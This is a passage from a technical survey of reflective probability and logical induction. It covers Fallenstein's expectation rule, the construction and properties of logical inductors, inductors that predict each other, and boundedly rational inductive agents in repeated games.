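Another construction weakens the interval rule so that an assignment can be certain of its own reflectivity. It uses a rule that Fallenstein proposed for expectations. Let E[X] be the agent's expectation of a quantity X. The rule is

E[E[X]] = E[X],

where the inner E[X] is the agent's own expectation, treated as an unknown quantity. If E[X] is 0.5, the interval rule would make the agent certain that E[X] lies between 0.49 and 0.51. The new rule would also allow it to give probability 1/2 each to the values 0.3 and 0.7, because their average is 0.5.

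Some E satisfies this rule and also gives probability 1 to the statement that E satisfies it. The proof that this is impossible for the interval rule uses the step that if P(L) is below 1, then P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(L) is below 1. The rule for expectations does not imply this step, because it fixes only an average.

The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem. A candidate F may violate the rule, so an assignment that describes F accurately can't be certain that the rule holds. The proof therefore requires a confidence of only 1 − d in the rule, where d is the distance from F to the nearest expectation H that obeys the rule.

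To reach this confidence, the proof mixes two assignments. The agent gives weight 1 − d to its expectations being those of H, and weight d to their being those of a third function J, chosen so that the weighted average of H and J is F. For example, if F gives X the value 0.50, H gives it 0.52 and d is 0.1, then J must give it 0.32, because 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.50. At a fixed point the candidate obeys the rule, so d is 0 and the required confidence is 1.

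If d were 0.01 instead, J would have to give X the value −1.48, even if X always lies between 0 and 1. The underlying axioms must therefore allow the agent's expectation of a quantity to lie far outside that quantity's range. The construction also covers only quantities that are provably well defined and between fixed bounds under the axioms.

This E, unlike the distribution with the halting oracle, comes from a fixed-point theorem that gives no way to calculate it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* conjectures that a formula can define a distribution that obeys the rule for expectations about itself.

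## Logical inductors: computable beliefs that become accurate over time

As the previous section showed, no program can compute a coherent assignment over arithmetic. A logical inductor produces a table of probabilities each day and revises it as it calculates for longer. Each day's table is computable, but the probabilities become coherent only in the limit. *Logical Induction* defines these programs and constructs one. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents them as one answer to what probability to give a statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved, a question that FairBot's proof search leaves open.

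### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

On day n, the inductor gives each sentence φ a fraction between 0 and 1, written Pₙ(φ). We can read this as the price in dollars of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process lists theorems. By day n, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that outputs a trading formula for each day n in time polynomial in n. The formula gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices through day n. To value the trader's holdings, we consider every assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes the theorems listed so far true. A trader exploits the prices if its net worth never falls below some fixed level under any of these assignments, but has no upper limit. A logical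 inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence appears on the list of theorems on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. From then on, every share is worth $1 under all remaining assignments. The trader's profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so the inductor must raise the price.

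A trader can also profit from sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted in arithmetic. Suppose φ and ψ are two such sentences, but "φ or ψ" is a theorem. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once the theorem is on the list, they are worth at least $10, no matter which of the two sentences is true.

### The algorithm

The traders respond to the day's prices, and the algorithm sets those prices by anticipating the trades. This circularity could cause trouble. For example, let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 1/2". A trader that buys one share of χ whenever the price is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise would trade at every price and earn at least 50 cents on each trade. The requirement that trades vary continuously with prices rules this trader out, because a trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must then do neither at some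 price in between.

The algorithm first lists all efficient traders. No program can check whether another always runs in polynomial time, so each entry pairs a program with a polynomial. If the program doesn't produce a valid formula within the time given by the polynomial, it doesn't trade that day. On day n, the algorithm uses the first n entries.

Next, it caps losses. For each trader and each budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars, it makes a copy of the trader and scales down the copy's trades so that the copy can't lose more than b dollars under any assignment that fits the theorems so far. It then combines all the copies into one trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. Above some budget that a program can calculate, the cap changes nothing, so the infinite sum reduces to a finite one. The combined trader can lose at most the sum of b × 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ over all k and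 b, which is $2. If any trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, because $2 of losses can't cancel an unlimited gain.

The last step is to find prices that the combined trader can't exploit. Start with a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The trader trades on only finitely many sentences, and its trades vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it can't make a profit.

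A fixed point may be uncomputable, as we saw with Baigger's map, but the algorithm doesn't need the exact one. By continuity, there are fractional prices close enough to the fixed point that the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n under any assignment. The algorithm goes through all tables of fractions until it finds one that meets this condition, which it can check by trying every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. For example, suppose that on day 10 the combined trader would buy 10(1/2 − p) shares of χ at price p, or sell if this number is negative. The permitted gain is 2⁻¹⁰ dollars, about a tenth of a cent, and every price within 0.00019 of 1/2 meets the condition. Over all days, the combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the prices.

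### Predicting programs before running them

The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling it at a high one. The limits form a coherent assignment of probabilities. A program that gave every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof would also reach 1 for every theorem in the limit, but the inductor's prices reflect patterns much earlier.

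Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems that some program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are. *Logical Induction* proves that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. If the price of φₙ on day n were below 0.99 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect at least a cent of profit and start again.

For example, suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but arithmetic can't prove this for all inputs, and running the program on input n takes far longer than n days. For each n, "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is provable by running the program. The inductor's probability for this sentence on day n therefore approaches 1 as n grows, even though the run would finish long after day n. Its probabilities for the three outputs approach a total of 1, even if it can't identify the correct one. If no efficient method can find a further pattern in the outputs,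 its probabilities approach their frequencies. Similarly, assuming that very late digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, it gives each of them a probability near 10% of being 7.

The halting problem limits these predictions, but a logical inductor can still learn to predict halting in some cases. If a program can efficiently list programs that all halt, the inductor's probability on day n that the nth one halts approaches 1. If the listed programs provably run forever, the probability approaches 0. If a program runs forever but arithmetic can't prove it, the probability that it halts stays positive in the limit. But the probability on day n that it halts within f(n) steps approaches 0 for every computable function f.

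### Expected values and conditional probabilities

For a quantity X between 0 and 1 that arithmetic can define, the inductor's expectation on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)) / n.

On day 4, if the probabilities that X exceeds 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the expectation is their average, 2.4/4 = 0.6. The grid of thresholds becomes finer each day, and the expectations converge.

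X can be the probability that another program produces a given output. Suppose the programs B₁, B₂, B₃, … all halt almost surely. Let Xₙ be the brute-force method's estimate, to within 1/n, of the probability that Bₙ prints 1. If every Xₙ lies between 0.6 and 0.7, the inductor's expectation of Xₙ on day n approaches that range, even if the brute-force method would take far longer than n days to compute Xₙ.

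The inductor's conditional probabilities are ratios of prices:

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ).

Both prices are fractions, so a program can divide them exactly. It doesn't have to search for a lower bound on the denominator, as it did for other conditional probabilities. If Pₙ(ψ) is 0, *Logical Induction* sets the result to 1. It also caps the ratio at 1, because an inductor may at first give "φ and ψ" a higher price than ψ. If those prices were 0.12 and 0.01, for example, the uncapped ratio would be 12.

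The conditional prices given ψ form a logical inductor for arithmetic with ψ added as an axiom, so all the results about inductors hold for them too, as long as ψ is consistent with arithmetic. We can also condition on a growing list of observations. If we add symbols for unknown bits that the axioms don't restrict, the limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's predictor M, so conditioning them on observed bits gives predictions like M's. The limiting prices are only limit-computable.

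The guarantee does not hold if arithmetic refutes ψ. This matters for predicting agents because, if B's credence is 0.7, "B's credence is 0.6" is a refutable sentence about a program. The inductor's probability for that sentence goes to 0, and so does its probability for the sentence's conjunction with anything else. The ratio of the two probabilities may look sensible before the refutation is found, just as a mathematician in 1993 could reasonably discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but no theorem guarantees this.

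### The inductor's probabilities about itself

An inductor is a program, so arithmetic can describe its prices and the inductor can assign probabilities to those descriptions. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that a program can write down efficiently, let a and b be fractions, and let δ₁, δ₂, … be efficiently computable positive tolerances that shrink to 0. By the introspection theorem, there are errors ε₁, ε₂, … that also shrink to 0, such that on every day n:

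- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") is above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") is below εₙ.

If the price is within δₙ of a or b, the theorem guarantees nothing. This tolerance lets traders react continuously. As Pₙ(φₙ) moves into the interval, a trader can gradually increase its order for the sentence about the interval, reaching full size at a distance δₙ from the endpoint. The interval rule of Christiano and colleagues has no tolerance or error, but no computable coherent assignment can satisfy it.

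The inductor also has stable probabilities for paradoxical sentences. Let χₙ be the sentence "Pₙ(χₙ) is below p". If the price Pₙ(χₙ) were below p by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days and a trader could profit by buying it. If the price were above p by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false and a trader could profit by selling it. The price therefore converges to p. With p = 0.8, the price gets so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below, and the proportion of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. A reflective oracle handles the program Reverser by answering at random, but the inductor's price is deterministic, so anyone with time to run the inductor can find out whether χₙ is true.

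Let f(n) be a day after n that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n). *Logical Induction* proves that the difference between Eₙ(Xₙ), the inductor's estimate on day n, and Eₙ(E_f(n)(Xₙ)), its expectation on day n of its estimate on day f(n), shrinks to 0 as n grows. So an inductor that expects to raise its estimate later raises it now. The difference between Eₙ(Xₙ) and Eₙ(Eₙ(Xₙ)), the inductor's expectation of its current estimate, also shrinks to 0, which is an approximate form of the rule that Fallenstein proposed for averages.

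The self-trust theorem comes closer to a reflection principle. It doesn't use the sharp condition "my probability for φₙ on day f(n) will be above p". Instead, it uses a weight w that is 0 if this later probability is at most p, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from p + δₙ upwards. If we count φₙ as 1 when true and 0 when false, the theorem states that

Eₙ(φₙ × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w) − error,

where the error shrinks to 0. Dividing by Eₙ(w) gives roughly "given that my later probability will be above p, φₙ has probability at least p now". The division is informative only if Eₙ(w) doesn't shrink to 0 as well.

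The ramp is necessary because of sentences such as "on day f(n), my probability for this sentence will be below 1/2". If the later probability is at least 1/2, the sentence is false, so an inductor should not adopt its later probability when it conditions on that sharp threshold. The later probability will be very close to 1/2, either slightly above or slightly below. A ramp from 0.49 to 0.50 gives nearly full weight to both cases, so the sentence has a conditional probability of about 1/2, as the theorem requires. A ramp from 0.50 to 0.51 gives almost no weight to either case, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0.

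### When the probabilities become accurate

All these results concern what happens as n grows, and no program can calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for an ε and a day after the computed one on which the sentence's price is 1 − ε or lower. If the sentence isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always finish, and we could decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, which no program can do.

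The criterion also guarantees nothing about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. If we set every price on day 23 to 0, the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can't make an unlimited profit from finitely many days. An agent that faces a single important question therefore can't use the criterion to judge whether today's answer is any good.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. For 100 sentences, it has to check about 10³⁰ combinations of truth values for each candidate table of prices. *Logical Induction* presents it, like Solomonoff's predictor, as a theoretical ideal that might inspire practical methods. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, points out that the theory also gives no upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited resources can do, and no usable estimates of how much computation a task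 needs.

An inductor must take longer to run than the traders it resists. If a program could compute Pₙ(χₙ) in polynomial time, a trader could run it before placing its order, then buy a share of χₙ if the price will be below p and sell one otherwise. The order would be a fixed number, so it would be continuous in the price, and it would always make a profit.

Logical inductors are consistent with the proof that no predictor can be accurate about every program. A program D can compute the inductor's day-n probability that D prints 1, then print 1 if that probability is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. For large n, the probability is close to 1/2, so it is wrong by about 1/2 whatever D prints. It moves to 0 or 1 on later days, once the deductive process has established what D prints.

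### Two inductors that predict each other

Suppose P and Q are two logical inductors over arithmetic. Each computes its daily prices by a calculation that always halts. P can assign probabilities to statements about Q's prices without running Q, so there is no regress. If a program can efficiently write down a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, ..., then Qₙ(φₙ), the probability Q gives φₙ on day n, approaches 1. From some day on, "Qₙ(φₙ) is above 0.9" is therefore also a theorem, which arithmetic can prove by tracing Q's calculation, so P's probability for that statement approaches 1 too. The same argument applies to Q's probabilities about P's probabilities about Q, and so on at every fixed level. P and Q also converge to the same value for any sentence that arithmetic can prove or refute, but the logical induction criterion doesn't require them to agree about other sentences.

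The situation is different when each agent reacts to the other's predictions. In matching pennies, where A again wants the bits to match, let A play 1 on day n if its probability that B plays 1 is at least 1/2, and let B play 1 if its probability that A plays 1 is below 1/2. If both agents run the same inductor on the same list of theorems, they have identical prices, and both probabilities approach 1/2. If the price of "B plays 1" were clearly above 1/2 on infinitely many days, A would play 1 on those days, and traders could profit by buying "A plays 1" until its price approached 1. But B would then play 0, and traders could profit by selling "B plays 1". The other cases lead to similar contradictions. A shared inductor has the same role here as a shared reflective oracle, except that its answers are computable and only approximately consistent.

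This argument fails for separate inductors, because the traders in P's market can't react to Q's current prices. Two agents that use separate logical inductors need not reach an equilibrium. *Logical Induction* notes that the framework also works with other limits on the traders' running time, so suppose that A uses an inductor P that can't be exploited even by traders with enough time to run Q. P is still a logical inductor by the original definition. Its traders can run Q to find out what B will play, so A's predictions become accurate, and from some day on A wins every round.

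From then on, A plays 1 exactly when Q's probability that A plays 1 is below 1/2. This makes "A plays 1" the paradoxical sentence χₙ for Q, so its probability approaches 1/2. Q's probability that A and B play the same bit, which means B loses the round, approaches 1. Both probabilities are reasonable, but B still loses because its rule turns a probability near 1/2 into a definite bit that A can calculate, whereas B could win half the rounds by flipping a coin.

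### Choosing actions

An agent could use an inductor to calculate its expected reward conditional on each action and take the action with the highest value. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that this fails because of the actions the agent doesn't take, a problem Garrabrant described in 2017. If a deterministic agent takes action a, "the agent takes action b" is refutable, so the expected reward given b is another ratio of prices that both go to 0. The agent may reject b because of a low estimate that it never tests. Choosing actions partly at random would solve the problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think a theory of rationality should require it.

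The theory of boundedly rational inductive agents avoids assigning values to actions that the agent doesn't take. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as a number between 0 and 1, and then sees only the reward it gets. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every round and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. First, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations, and the total amount by which rewards fall short of its promises in those tests must grow without limit.

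Such an agent can hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The winner determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance in each round so that it gets further chances. For example, hypothesis i can receive 1/(ni²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances then add up to infinity over time, but the total allowance paid out in each round shrinks to 0.

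Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the theory with an offer that refers to the agent. Option 0 pays 1/2. Option 1 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0 in this round, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts could not always take the better option, because option 1 is better exactly when the agent takes option 0. The hypothesis "take option 0 and expect 1/2" always predicts the payoff correctly, so the inductive agent can estimate less than 1/2 only finitely often. It must then earn at least 1/2 on average, and since option 1 pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, the share of rounds in which the agent takes option 0 approaches 1.

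The agent's running time is much better understood than that of logical inductors. If computing the hypotheses takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs on the order of g(t) × q(t) steps, where q grows without limit but can do so as slowly as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers all hypotheses of this kind can't run in g(t) steps. On average, the agent earns at least as much as any option whose payoff it can efficiently guarantee, and at least the mean payoff of an option that looks random to it. These guarantees again hold only in the long run, and they don't provide probabilities for statements in general.

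When two such agents play the same game in every round, they can converge to many different joint distributions of actions. If a distribution gives each player more than it could guarantee by committing to a single action, then some pair of these agents converges to a distribution arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, defecting guarantees 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so the agents can learn to cooperate in almost every round. They cooperate without any threat of later punishment, because each agent tries to maximise only its current reward.

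In matching pennies, no fixed action guarantees a player any wins, so the theorem also allows agents that settle into a pattern in which B wins only 1% of the rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of the agents' actions converge to equilibria in which players randomize. They conjecture that logical inductors with random or pseudorandom choices could be used to build agents that meet their criterion.
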